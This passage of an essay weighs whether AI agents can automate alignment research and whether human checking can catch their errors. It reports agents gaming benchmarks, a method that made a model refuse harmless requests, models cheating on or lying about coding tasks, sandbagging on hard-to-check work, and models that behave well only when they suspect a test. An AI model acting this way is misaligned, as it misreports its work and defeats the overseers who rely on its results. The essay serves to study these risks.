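Chen and colleagues don't regard this as a direct comparison, mainly because the people couldn't iterate. A researcher whose idea failed on one benchmark never found out, while the agents saw their scores and tried again. On three of the seven problems, no human idea both passed the ability check and scored above zero, which suggests that the one-shot rule hurt the researchers badly. Chen and colleagues add that researchers at leading laboratories might have had better ideas, with more time and resources to develop them.

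The agents' score is also the best of roughly 150, and the highest of many noisy measurements is usually too high. If 150 methods were equally good and each score had random error with a standard deviation of three points, the best one would look about eight points better than it really was. The size of the agents' lead also depends on which human result they are compared with. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 percent of the gap on average and the human proposals 20 percent, but that Claude's best method did only 20 percent better than the best human proposal.

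### Starting from human ideas

Chen and colleagues also tested whether people could help by choosing the direction. They compared 30 runs that each started from one human idea with 30 runs in which the agents chose for themselves, and the two groups performed about equally well. In a separate test on jailbreaks, they gave teams one human idea, five different ideas or none, and ran each arrangement seven times. The teams with no human ideas finished slightly ahead, though the difference was within the uncertainty. Five ideas made the early attempts more varied, but that variety disappeared within about 20 methods.

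The experiment shows only that one more idea from an experienced person added little to what the agents could already find in the literature, not that human ideas are useless to them. Every run began with a survey of published work, so every agent had access to years of human ideas whether or not a researcher gave it another one. On sycophancy, 98 percent of the methods used one published approach, training the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, and the agents spent most of their effort refining it.

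It is less clear why different starting points helped in April but not in August. In *FML-bench* (2026), a comparison of six AI research agents, those that kept improving their best result tended to do well when improvements were easy to find, while those that explored more widely did better when improvements were rare. This could be one reason for the difference, because the August problems already had well-developed fixes in the literature, and refining one of them may have been enough. The April and August studies also used different Claude models, which makes it hard to isolate the cause.

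Research outside safety offers similar evidence. In *Automating ML for Science*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) gave four coding agents 20 benchmarks from fields such as chemistry and ecology, with eight GPUs and 12 hours for each run. At least one agent beat the best published result on every benchmark, but the gains came almost entirely from familiar engineering, such as adjusting the learning rate or using a larger model. When the researchers added instructions for generating ideas and managing experiments, Claude Opus's average improvement rose from 10.4 to 20.1 percent with the same computing budget. Better research practices produced gains that the agents had missed even with plenty of computing power.

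### Why evaluation could become the limit

After the April study, Anthropic concluded that the core bottleneck in alignment research could move from generating ideas to evaluating them, by which it means setting up experiments well enough that people can trust the results. Wen and colleagues describe the task as finding measures that agents can improve without overfitting, meaning without learning peculiarities of the test that don't carry over to anything else. None of the authors had predicted the ways the agents gamed the setup, and some methods that relied on patterns in the data also passed tests on harder examples.

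In the August study, Chen and colleagues measured how much results depend on the benchmark used. One team of agents worked on a single benchmark for prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions hidden in the material it is reading. The team's best method closed 70.9 percent of the gap on that benchmark. It closed only 2 percent on a second prompt-injection benchmark and minus 11.9 percent on a third, where the model got worse. Three larger teams, each working on a different jailbreak benchmark, also improved their own scores but on average made almost no difference on benchmarks they hadn't seen.

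More trials may also keep raising benchmark scores after the models' behavior stops improving. For two problems, Chen and colleagues ran Petri audits on methods from different points in the rankings, scoring bad behavior from 1 to 10. On deception, the untrained model scored 7.5, a method near the middle of the rankings scored 5.4 and the winner scored 5.7. On prompt injection, the scores were 8.7, 2.5 and 2.1. The agents' progress beyond the mid-ranked methods therefore made little difference to the audit scores. They treat this as an open question because they tested so few methods. The small models may already have been close to the best behavior they could learn in half an hour of training.

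In a week-long run on a larger model, 12 agents tried to fix ten problems at once. Their highest-scoring method beat the best accepted one on nine of the ten, but the researchers rejected it because the model had started refusing harmless requests. Of the 73 rejections, 69 involved too many refusals. The researchers had expected this and added a check for it. Without that check, the agents would have produced a less useful model with a better safety score. The check serves the same purpose as the sycophancy study's questions in which the user is right.

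The August researchers checked their shared tests by hand, reading about 25 examples and 25 model responses per benchmark to make sure that the labels were correct and that the benchmark measured the intended behavior. With four to six safety benchmarks for each of ten problems, that comes to roughly 2,000 to 3,000 items. The agents proposed 1,601 methods. At 15 hours each, checking them all would take about 24,000 hours, or 12 years for one person working full-time. This difference in work is the strongest reason to think that running many experiments can make up for limited checking, as long as a shared test is good enough to rule out most of the methods.

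Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. In 60 hours it tried more than 50 solutions, and the best one, with about 2,400 training examples, closed 65 percent of the safety gap. Anthropic's full alignment training closed 72 percent in the released Opus 4.8. The agent's result is better evidence that agents can help with production models than the Sonnet 4 trial was. But the 65 percent comes from the same Petri audit the agent was working to improve, so there was no held-out test like the one the smaller models faced.

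### How much of safety research can have a score

Both studies began after people had chosen the problem and decided how to measure success. Leike thinks people can do the same for much of the field. PGR already works as a measure for weak-to-strong supervision and some related areas. Automated audits can measure how well production models behave, and automated attacks can test whether a monitoring system stops a model that is trying to cause harm. Elsewhere, he suggests that researchers write a detailed scoring guide, let agents optimize against it, and revise it until it is hard to game. The forum post *Takes on Automating Alignment* (2026) urges researchers to try turning a question into a form that agents can optimize before working on it themselves.

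Creating such a measure can take a lot of work, and many existing benchmarks are unsuitable. When Zhong and colleagues looked through 497 benchmark papers from one conference, only ten met their requirements. That figure overstates the problem, because they also excluded papers that weren't about science. But even the chosen benchmarks needed substantial human work, including supplying missing training code and splitting the data in new ways, before agents could use them reliably.

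In safety research, the failure that researchers want to detect may also not yet exist in a form they can study. In *Towards alignment auditing as a numbers go up science* (2025), Sam Marks proposes measuring auditing methods by how well they uncover problems that people have deliberately planted in a model. By one estimate in the comments on the post, one such model took 8 to 12 months of full-time work to build, though a similar one might now take 1.5 to 3. One critic argued that a bad measure is worse than none because it misleads people, and that the problems behind the biggest scientific advances are the hardest to define in advance. Marks agreed about bad measures but thought this one could be good if researchers developed it carefully.

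Joe Carlsmith's essay *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025) distinguishes work that tries to raise a number from ordinary scientific investigation and from conceptual research, which is the hardest to evaluate. In Africa's categories, both of Anthropic's studies fall under specified execution and open-ended technical work, because researchers had already formalized the problems. The studies provide good evidence that agents can make up for weak judgment about which method to try next, but almost none that agents can choose a good measure or decide which danger deserves attention. Nobody has published a reliable estimate of how much safety research requires each kind of judgment.

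Chen and colleagues point out that some failures have no benchmark because they are rare or have only just appeared, and that others may show up only after an agent has worked for days. Researchers can run hundreds of half-hour experiments on sycophancy, but not on a failure that takes a week to observe once. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) warn in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that an agent's errors could go undetected on tasks where people's judgment is systematically wrong. A scoring guide might not help, because its writers could have made the same mistake.

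## The view that human checking misses the errors that matter most

The bottleneck argument assumes that a competent person who spends enough hours on a result will find out whether it is right. In the earlier example, the researcher's problem was finding the 5 or 15 hours needed. Bowkis, Buhl, Pfau and Irving of the UK government's AI Security Institute argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (May 2026) that this assumption fails for an important part of alignment research. They think people could check agents' work at length, find nothing wrong, and release a dangerous system as a result. If they are right, safety research is limited by the accuracy of human judgment as well as by the hours available, and hiring more reviewers helps only with the hours.

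### What a safety assessment has to establish

The argument concerns a plan for ensuring the safety of AI systems far more capable than people. Several researchers have proposed some form of it. Developers begin with an agent they trust, Agent 0, which helps them work out how to align its more capable successor, Agent 1. If the research persuades them that Agent 1 is safe, they release it, and it helps with Agent 2. At each step, somebody has to turn a large body of research into a single estimate of the probability that the next agent isn't scheming, meaning covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden goal. Bowkis and colleagues call this estimate an overall safety assessment. It could be a long risk report or one manager's opinion after reading the results.

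A good assessment has to show a low risk and be calibrated. If a developer's assessments are calibrated, then among agents rated as having a 1 percent chance of scheming, about one in a hundred is a schemer. Nobody can tell from a low risk estimate alone whether it is calibrated.

Bowkis and colleagues write about a situation in which the agents aren't trying to sabotage the research, but it contains errors that nobody notices, so the developers are confident in a wrong conclusion. The misjudged agent would then help to assess its successor. They set aside the cases where the plan fails because Agent 0 was scheming and sabotaged the research, or because nobody found a way to align Agent 1.

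### Two judgments that people make badly

The argument is about fuzzy tasks on which people are systematically wrong. Many fuzzy tasks cause no trouble. Few people could write down a rule for recognizing a bus in a photograph, but they correctly agree on which photographs contain one. In contrast, 19th-century physicists widely accepted that light travels through a medium called the aether, although they had little evidence for it. A larger panel of reviewers in 1880 would have shared the mistake, since physicists gave up the idea only after the Michelson–Morley experiments of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905.

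Bowkis and colleagues think an overall safety assessment depends on two tasks of this kind. One is measuring what you care about. Researchers can't safely test whether a very capable model would cause a catastrophe by giving it the chance, so they measure substitutes, such as scores on honesty tests, signals from inside the model, or the behavior of weaker models. Someone then has to judge how much these substitutes reveal about the real danger. In the sycophancy study, spending 15 hours to confirm the drop from 38 to 22 percent wouldn't show whether trivia questions were the right measure.

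The other task is combining evidence from many studies when their uncertainties are correlated, so that if one study is wrong, others are more likely to be wrong too. The combined assessment can be bad even if every study reports its own result and uncertainty correctly.

### Ten studies with one shared flaw

Suppose ten studies test whether a new model is safe, and each has a 20 percent chance of passing an unsafe model. If the studies' mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten pass an unsafe model is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million.

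Now suppose there is a 5 percent chance that all ten studies share a flaw that makes them pass an unsafe model. For example, they might all be designed on the assumption that the model can't tell a test from ordinary use, when in fact it can and behaves well whenever it suspects a test. An unsafe model will then pass all ten at least 5 percent of the time, roughly 500,000 times as often as it would if the studies' errors were independent.

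Examining the studies one at a time wouldn't show whether they share a flaw, because each could have an error rate of 20 percent either way. The shared flaw would account for 5 points of that, and each study's separate mistakes for the rest. When the flaw is absent, each study would pass an unsafe model about 15.8 percent of the time, since 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.158 = 0.2. The chance that n studies all pass an unsafe model is then 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.158ⁿ.

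| Studies that all pass an unsafe model | Independent mistakes | 5 percent chance of a shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 7.4% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 5.4% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 5.01% |
| 10 | 0.00001% | 5.00% |

After the third study, ninety more that share the flaw would leave the risk at 5 percent. One more study with the same 20 percent error rate but without the flaw would cut it to 1 percent.

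The same mistake distorts the estimate of overall risk. Suppose the developers initially think the model has a one in five chance of being unsafe, and that a safe model would always pass. If they treat the ten passes as independent, they will put the remaining risk at about one in 39 million. If they allow for the shared flaw, they will put it at one in 81. Banks made a similar mistake before the 2008 financial crisis, when they priced bundles of mortgages as if many homeowners were unlikely to default together.

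The 5 percent is invented. In practice, the developers have to estimate how likely it is that all their studies share a mistake they haven't thought of. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that all rely on the same theory of why AI agents behave as they do. They also point out that correlations can change suddenly. If a new model learns to interfere with its own training, every study that ruled this out as beyond the model's abilities becomes unreliable at once.

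Basing the assessment on a handful of the best studies would make the overlaps easier to see. But if an agent picks the studies, the developers have to trust its judgment about which ones matter.

### Why agents' errors may be harder to spot

Bowkis and colleagues concede that people make all these mistakes too, but they give five reasons to expect that errors in automated research will be harder to find.

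Developers train agents partly on human approval, which discourages the errors that reviewers notice but not the ones they miss. Over time, a growing share of the remaining errors look right to a person.

Reviewers know roughly which mistakes to expect from a human colleague, but agents make mistakes that a person wouldn't think to look for. For example, an agent might save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model being tested that it is taking a test. Models can also pick up on subtle clues about who wrote a text, so the same information could leak in ways that no reviewer would check for.

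*More correlated research.* Copies of one model share training data and weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training. If ten copies build ten studies and each has the habit of naming files this way, that shared habit would explain the flaw in the worked example.

As the number of studies grows from ten to a thousand, the number of pairs that might share a flaw grows from 45 to 499,500. Reviewers with a thousand studies to check are also likely to hurry.

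The argument for a method of aligning a system far more capable than people may rest on concepts that no person can follow. In that case, reviewers couldn't find even a simple error in the argument.

These reasons aren't equally strong. The file name is a poor example of a hidden mistake, because anyone who looked at the file would see the problem. A strange error can also be easier to notice than a familiar one. Optimization pressure affects people too, since researchers learn what referees like. Developers could reduce the correlation by using models from different companies, though those models may have learned from much of the same text. The fifth reason is about future systems and has little bearing on the experiments agents run today.

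Bowkis and colleagues support their view mostly with reasoning. As evidence, they cite tests in which current models cheated on impossible coding tasks or lied about finishing them, but they acknowledge that people can catch many such errors fairly easily. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt describes something closer to their concern. His impression in April was that models often barely tried on tasks that were very hard to check, such as conceptual writing, but developers have since released newer models.

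Errors could also spread if agents begin to choose the measures of success, which people chose in Anthropic's weak-to-strong study. If an agent proposed a subtly flawed score, every method that other agents found by raising that score would inherit the flaw.

### Why more hours of review wouldn't fix this

Suppose agents produce 100 faulty results. Given enough time, a careful reviewer would recognize the fault in 80 of them, but the other 20 look right to her. She catches 40 if she spends five hours on each result and 76 if she spends 15. The extra time is worthwhile, but even after 50 hours on each result she would still approve the 20 that look right to her.

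Now suppose the developer trains the next agent on her verdicts. For the same amount of work, it produces ten faulty results of the kind she rejects and still produces 20 of the kind she approves. She reviews as carefully as before and finds nine or ten faults instead of 76. She may well conclude that the agents have become very reliable. They have improved, with 30 faulty results instead of 100, but she now catches only about a third of the faults, down from three quarters, and she can't tell this from her record. The 20 could grow if training also rewards especially persuasive mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues therefore think automated research could contain more errors after review than comparable human research, though they don't claim it will.

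In most fields, later experiments or failed products eventually expose bad results that reviewers missed. This correction works well in physics, where researchers can easily test their hypotheses, and less well in psychology. In alignment, the release of a dangerous system might be what exposes the mistake.

Charlie Griffin's *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (2026), a note for his colleagues at the same institute, describes a trade-off between feedback that is direct and feedback that is safe. A drug developer can test a compound in a petri dish, which harms nobody but may not predict how patients respond, or give it to patients, which is informative but may kill them. Researchers trying to make AI more capable can test ideas more safely. If an idea is bad, the model scores worse on benchmarks or earns less money, and they try something else. Griffin thinks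 whether automated alignment research can keep up depends largely on finding tasks whose feedback is both reasonably safe and reasonably direct.

Such feedback exists for some problems, including the ten failures in the August study by Chen and colleagues, all of which public benchmarks already measure. If the sycophancy researcher is wrong, users will be worse off, but they will complain and the company can fix the mistake by retraining the model. The missing-feedback argument applies mainly to rare, severe failures and to models capable of hiding their behavior. It is therefore a weak reason to distrust most of the experiments agents run now, but a much better reason to distrust a verdict that a very capable model is safe.

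Better reviewing might still help. Bowkis and colleagues mention choosing and training reviewers carefully, requiring agents to point out their important decisions, and using structured panels that follow procedures such as the Delphi method, in which experts give separate estimates and revise them over several rounds. They consider these measures "likely to be insufficient" because human judgment is fundamentally limited. They give no data on how much the measures would help, so experiments could most easily change this part of their argument.

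### Judging the process as well as the result

Joe Carlsmith discussed much of this problem a year earlier in *Can we safely automate alignment research*. He distinguishes evaluating an output from evaluating the process that produced it. To find out whether a string theory textbook is accurate, you can read it and try to follow the physics, or you can ask who wrote and reviewed it. Most checking mixes the two. A detective believes Bob's alibi partly because it is detailed and consistent, and partly because Bob seems unlikely to be able to invent a story that good. If Bob were superintelligent, the same alibi would be much weaker evidence.

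A reviewer who can't judge a result directly can study how the agent behaves on problems she can judge. Carlsmith suggests training an AI on physics problems of difficulty level 1 and testing it on level 2, to get evidence about level 3, which people can't grade. Interpretability tools could also show whether the AI is trying to give a correct answer.

Bowkis and colleagues call this approach generalization, and they object that nobody can measure how well an agent generalizes to a task nobody can grade. An agent that has learned to give correct answers and one that has learned to give answers graders approve would get the same marks on levels 1 and 2, where the graders are right. Their answers would differ only on level 3, where the graders are wrong and can't see the difference. Evidence from inside the model might distinguish the two agents, if the tools were good enough. Carlsmith acknowledges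 that people usually have better evidence that a colleague is trying to do good research than they have about an AI.

He also finds some comfort in other sciences. Biologists and physicists have a good record of telling sound work from unsound without relying on a single score, and much alignment research is also experimental. Companies have strong commercial reasons to automate fields such as biology, so they will have to solve many of the same evaluation problems.

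But Carlsmith sees limits to this reassurance. If an undetected error wastes a training run, developers can start again, but they may not get a second chance after an error in the case for releasing a dangerous system. The solutions from biology might also arrive too late. He counts safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe) as partly conceptual research, the kind he finds hardest to evaluate, because someone has to combine different kinds of evidence into one estimate of risk. So he is more optimistic than Bowkis and colleagues about checking individual experiments, but his view of the overall assessment is much closer to theirs.

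### Training agents to report truthfully

In *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do* (2025), Joshua Clymer replies that graders need to recognize good ways of looking for the right answer but don't need to know the answer themselves. For example, they could check whether an agent changes its mind when the evidence changes and identifies the important uncertainties. He proposes that developers train agents on questions graders have no strong opinions about, such as how student loan policy affects university enrollment, and avoid questions such as whether guns should be legal. Developers would also train several agents under slightly different conditions and let them research and debate a hard question, such as whether to release a model, before giving a combined answer.

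To check that this works, Clymer suggests withholding post-2020 data during training and testing whether the agents can forecast later events or rediscover later results. He thinks that if the agents are about as earnest as human researchers, meaning only a little sycophantic and mostly trying to do the job, relying on them is no worse than relying on people.

Clymer admits that the proposal fails if the agents are badly misaligned. An agent that aimed to maximize human approval would appear to seek the truth during training, then stop seeking it when truth and approval conflicted. A commenter on his post argued that the problem arises even without such a goal, because graders would reward reasoning that *looks* careful, and distinguishing it from careful reasoning takes time and expertise. Clymer replied that agents trained this way would look for subtle flaws in their own work and find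 those that people would find. That would make the agents roughly as good as human reviewers, but it wouldn't help with errors that human reviewers miss.

His comparison with people also leaves out that copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Even if each copy were as honest and accurate as the average researcher, a thousand copies would still be worse than a thousand researchers. Training agents under slightly different conditions would help only to the extent that it changed which mistakes each one made.

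Developers could instead give agents' research less weight. If they gave a thousand agent-written papers about as much weight as ten human ones, they would be less likely to become overconfident, but they would lose most of the benefit of automation. They would also have to choose that weight without knowing how many of the agents' papers were wrong.

Bowkis and colleagues propose measuring how much different review methods can improve people's judgment, using tasks that experts can grade and non-experts can't. Non-experts would review an agent's work with different kinds of help, and researchers would compare their verdicts with the experts'. If some method regularly brought the two into agreement, there would be less reason to think that human judgment sets a fixed limit. The test relies on the experts being right, so it can't directly cover questions that the experts also get wrong.

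## The view that models will take over the judging too

Some researchers accept that human judgment limits safety research today but expect the limit to be temporary, because they think models will acquire research judgment as a skill. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Favaro and Clark suggest that research taste "might be just another AI capability". They compare it to explaining why a joke is funny, working out what another person believes, and solving linguistic riddles, all of which language models once did badly and now do well.

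Favaro and Clark also think that AI progress rarely depends on flashes of insight. Big ideas such as the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, arrive years apart. In between, researchers make a system larger, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and Claude is already good at that. If Favaro and Clark are right, most judgment in research consists of small decisions about what to do next, which a model could learn to make without having big ideas.

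The remaining argument for this view is the trend in model abilities. Claude's success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks at Anthropic rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76 percent in May 2026. Abilities that are harder to define have followed the same curve as the rest, and Anthropic has not yet seen it flatten. But another Claude model judged the sessions, counting one as successful if the agent had clearly done the task without needing correction. If a researcher doesn't notice that an agent has written a biased grader, she won't correct it, and the session may well count as a success.

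The comparison with jokes has a weakness too. Anyone can tell at once whether an explanation of a joke is right, so developers had plenty of quick feedback to train on, but it may take years to learn whether a research direction was a good choice. Africa's criteria for easy automation, which include fast feedback and checking that takes little effort, suggest that models will acquire research taste later than the skills on Anthropic's list, if they acquire it at all.

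Anthropic says it is unclear whether today's training methods can produce this kind of judgment. In one scenario, which it considers unlikely, more computing power and data don't produce the ability that separates a great researcher from a competent one, and progress has to wait for a new idea. Clark (2026), in *Automating AI Research*, puts the chance of AI research and development with no human involvement by the end of 2028 at 60 percent or more. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts the chance of full automation by the same date a bit below 30 percent, up from about 15 percent. It forecasts the strongest near-term gains on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas, which are the tasks that need the least judgment.

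### Whether Claude can pick a better next step

Anthropic has one direct measurement of judgment, based on real sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as finding the cause of repeated training crashes or a low benchmark score. In each session, Anthropic found a point where the researcher took a detour that led the work astray before it recovered. It then showed various Claude models only what had happened before the detour and had them propose a next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model's step or the researcher's was better.

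Suppose the sycophancy researcher gets strange answers from one treated model and spends an afternoon rewriting the grader's instructions, when the cause is that she tested a half-trained copy. The model asked for the next step would be given her work up to the point where she turned to the grader. If it suggested checking which copy she had tested, the judge, knowing the cause, would prefer that to rewriting the instructions.

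In 129 such moments, Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, beat the researcher's choice 51 percent of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview beat it 64 percent in April 2026. With so few moments, each percentage has a margin of error of eight or nine points, so the improvement is probably real but its size is uncertain.

The 51 percent doesn't mean that Claude matched Anthropic's researchers. The set included only moments where the researcher had chosen badly, and almost any sensible alternative has a fair chance of beating a bad choice. Anthropic says the comparison isn't like-for-like, and uses the human choice as a fixed baseline for comparing models over time.

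The judge might also have favored suggestions that sounded like its own. To check, Anthropic ran the same test on 127 moments when the researcher's next move had been strong, and the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time. A judge that simply liked Claude's style would have chosen them much more often. The check doesn't remove the effect of hindsight, though, because the judge could still see where the researcher's step led. That knowledge favors the researcher on strong moves and the models on detours.

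The two results together give a rough idea of how Claude would do across a whole project. If a share *d* of a researcher's decisions are detours and the rest are strong moves, Claude's overall win rate would be 0.64*d* + 0.20(1 − *d*). That is about 24 percent if one decision in ten is a detour, and it reaches 50 percent only if 68 percent of decisions are. This is only an illustration, because many real decisions are neither good nor bad and Anthropic gives no figure for how common detours are. But a researcher who always took Claude's advice would give up many good steps to avoid a few bad ones. She can't take it only on the detours, because she doesn't know at the time that she is on one.

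The test also covers a narrow kind of judgment. In each session, somebody had already chosen the goal, and the outcome showed which steps had helped. Using trivia questions to measure sycophancy might be a mistake, but it wouldn't look like a detour in the record because the study would still run smoothly to the end.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

If models were taking over judgment, or if judgment mattered less than people think, AI research at the leading companies should be speeding up. Anthropic's figures are weak evidence of whether it is. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI, and Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower. METR (2026) had already reviewed a different staff survey, from Anthropic's February risk report, and found that it gave little evidence about risk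 because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

METR's assessment in the autumn had much better access, as described in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). For eleven weeks METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic. They held about fifteen interviews and studied data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the evaluators saw scores for unreleased models but didn't ask to try the models themselves.

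The main public evidence comes from one index, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. METR compared how fast the index had risen since October 2025 with how fast it rose from March 2024 to October 2025.

| Estimate | Recent pace relative to the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of the index | 1.9 times (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
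| Same index, other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment, using all its evidence | About 2 times (1.3 or 3 would not surprise it) |

At 1.9 times its earlier pace, Anthropic made nearly two years' worth of progress in one year. The interval covers only uncertainty in each model's score. The wider range comes mostly from different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, and Brinsa reports that most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well. The lower figure for all developers may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models, which would exaggerate the later rise, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies. The team wasn't unanimous about the overall judgment.

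METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models didn't cause the acceleration. It attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI, a subjective estimate, and thinks other factors played a large role in late 2025. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more. Another said hiring was probably the biggest factor. The first account describes faster execution, so it supports the argument for running many quick experiments more than the argument that models are acquiring taste. Staff did report "signs of life" in more autonomous work on model training.

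METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, according to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Of the assessment's findings, this one conflicts most with the view that human judgment will soon set the pace. It is also among the hardest to check, because outsiders can't see what METR learned about human review as a possible limit. According to Bot Mutiny, METR's list of what it had seen but couldn't describe included details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, likewise notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. METR writes that much of the withheld evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own and Anthropic's researchers were very uncertain about it. Anthropic had reported in June that code review was already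 a bottleneck. Both findings could be true, since a queue can slow some of the work while the work as a whole still accelerates.

### How much human work a doubling leaves room for

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) works out what the doubling implies about the people doing the research. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and didn't see the redacted evidence. A model's capabilities depend on how much computing power goes into training it and how efficiently the training methods use that power. If only the methods improve faster, they have to improve more than twice as fast to double overall progress. For example, if each source used to supply half of the progress, the methods have to improve three times as fast, because 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 = 2. Cotra allows for a speedup of two to three times.

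Better methods in turn come from researchers' work and from computing power for experiments. In Cotra's simple model, progress grows with the square root of each. If computing power for experiments grows no faster than before, speeding up progress two to three times requires work to speed up by the square of that, or four to nine times. Because good ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, she puts the speedup needed today at perhaps ten times, and calls this very uncertain. Anthropic staff reported a speedup of about 12 times in informal Slack polls, which METR treated as very loose evidence.

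By Amdahl's law, people can work ten times faster only if the part that AI doesn't speed up takes at most a tenth of the original time. That is 4 hours of a 40-hour study, but the sycophancy researcher needs 11 hours for scoping, checking and deciding. If Cotra's figure is right, either capability research involves much less of this work than the sycophancy study does, or AI is already speeding that work up.

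Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes the assumption about computing power. If AI makes researchers faster, Anthropic has a strong reason to give them proportionally more computing power for experiments, and he calculates that AI's share of the acceleration is below 50 percent once this is included. In his model, progress is proportional to (labor)^0.55 × (compute)^0.45. To find better methods 2.5 times as fast, labor would have to speed up about 5.3 times if computing power stayed the same, but only 2.5 times if both grew together. With a 2.5-times speedup in labor, people could still do up to 16 of the 40 hours of work themselves, which is more than the sycophancy researcher needs. So a doubling of progress doesn't by itself show that models have taken over any of the judging.

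### Why the speedup may not reach safety research

The index behind METR's estimate consists of tasks whose answers a computer or an expert can mark. As Griffin observed, bad ideas in capability research soon show up as worse scores. Researchers can therefore make faster progress by trying more ideas, even if they get no better at choosing them. In safety research, a score may rise while the danger stays the same. In the August study, for example, the top-ranked deception method did no better in the audit than one ranked near the middle.

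Even if Anthropic's models are now improving twice as fast at well-specified tasks, that is little evidence about whether a study showing that Claude isn't deceptive is correct. METR itself is uncertain how its figures relate to broader real-world ability. It also planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped that part of the work before METR reached a conclusion. There is no comparable outside estimate of how much AI has sped up safety research.

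A model that judges safety research has to be honest as well as capable, because it may be assessing evidence about itself or its successor. The next-step test measured only ability, and it used problems whose outcomes showed who was right. When a judge concludes that a very capable model isn't scheming, there is no such outcome to check the verdict against until something goes wrong.

In Anthropic's scenario where AI systems build their own successors, people move most of their effort to overseeing and verifying a growing "virtual lab". The AI systems might have enough research taste to find new solutions to the alignment problem, or small faults in today's models might grow with each generation until people lose control. Anthropic thinks it's possible that nobody could build the tools needed to tell which was happening. A model could therefore take over choosing experiments long before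 people had good reason to let it decide which safety results to trust.

### What the view predicts

If judgment is one more skill, several measurements should change in the next few years, and they should change differently if it remains scarce.

| Measurement | If models acquire judgment | If judgment stays scarce |
|---|---|---|
| Next-step test on strong human moves | Claude's win rate climbs from 20 percent toward half | It stays near 20 percent, even if Claude gets better at avoiding detours |
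| New evaluations designed by models | Experts find some as useful as their own | Experts still reject nearly all of them |
| Researchers' hours per study | Scoping and checking shrink as execution did | Nearly all the remaining hours go to scoping and checking |
| Review of flawed studies | Models find errors that experts missed | Models mostly find errors that experts would also find |

The evidence on the second row counts against this view so far, because METR's staff found none of the models' designs useful in November. The other rows need tests in which models choose whole experiments or review finished ones, and researchers have begun to run both kinds.

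The pace of AI progress is a poor test of this view. Progress could slow because of a shortage of chips or electricity even if models had excellent judgment. It could continue despite poor judgment from models, as long as researchers could still use benchmarks to tell good ideas from bad. Scores could also level off because the tests are too easy. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, meaning that models score close to the maximum.

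Clark's forecast will have been wrong if people at the leading companies still choose the research directions at the end of 2028 because models choose worse ones. If people still choose because they don't trust the models, or because regulators require it, models might have the judgment but not be allowed to use it. To tell the two cases apart, the companies would have to keep comparing models' choices with their researchers' choices, including on decisions that no model is allowed to make.

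## How much researcher time now goes into checking AI work

If judgment stays scarce while agents take over execution, researchers should spend a larger share of their time on checking, even if they check no more than before. In the sycophancy study, checking and deciding take 5 of the researcher's 40 hours, or 12.5 percent. If execution took none of her time, the same 5 hours would make up 45 percent of what remained. If checking and deciding grew to 15 hours, they would make up 71 percent. A larger share therefore doesn't by itself mean that each result takes longer to check. She could also keep her hours down by letting more results through unchecked, and a record of her time alone wouldn't show that.

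Most of the evidence comes from scientists in other fields and from software engineers, and very little of it counts hours.

### Scientists' messages and surveys

Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analyzed more than half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists who had joined a ChatGPT plan for researchers. All three work for OpenAI, Liao as a paid contractor. An automatic classifier sorted the messages by activity. To protect privacy, the team never read the messages, so nobody could check the classifier's labels by hand. On average, the scientists followed up on about a third of their requests by asking ChatGPT to clarify, check or revise its output. The rate was 38 percent for writing and 34 percent for research software, according to 智东西's *科学家拿AI干什么？* (2026). Scientists followed up more often on requests that needed more expertise, even within the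 same kind of task.

That last finding suggests that people put more effort into checking as the work gets harder, which fits the bottleneck argument. But follow-up messages are a poor measure of checking. They include requests to shorten a paragraph that the scientist found nothing wrong with, and they leave out an afternoon she spends testing the code herself. Checking without sending a message is probably common. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) cites interviews with 14 scientists who mostly checked AI-written code informally, by running it and looking at the output, reading it line by line, or asking the tool for an explanation. Only the last of these would appear in OpenAI's data.

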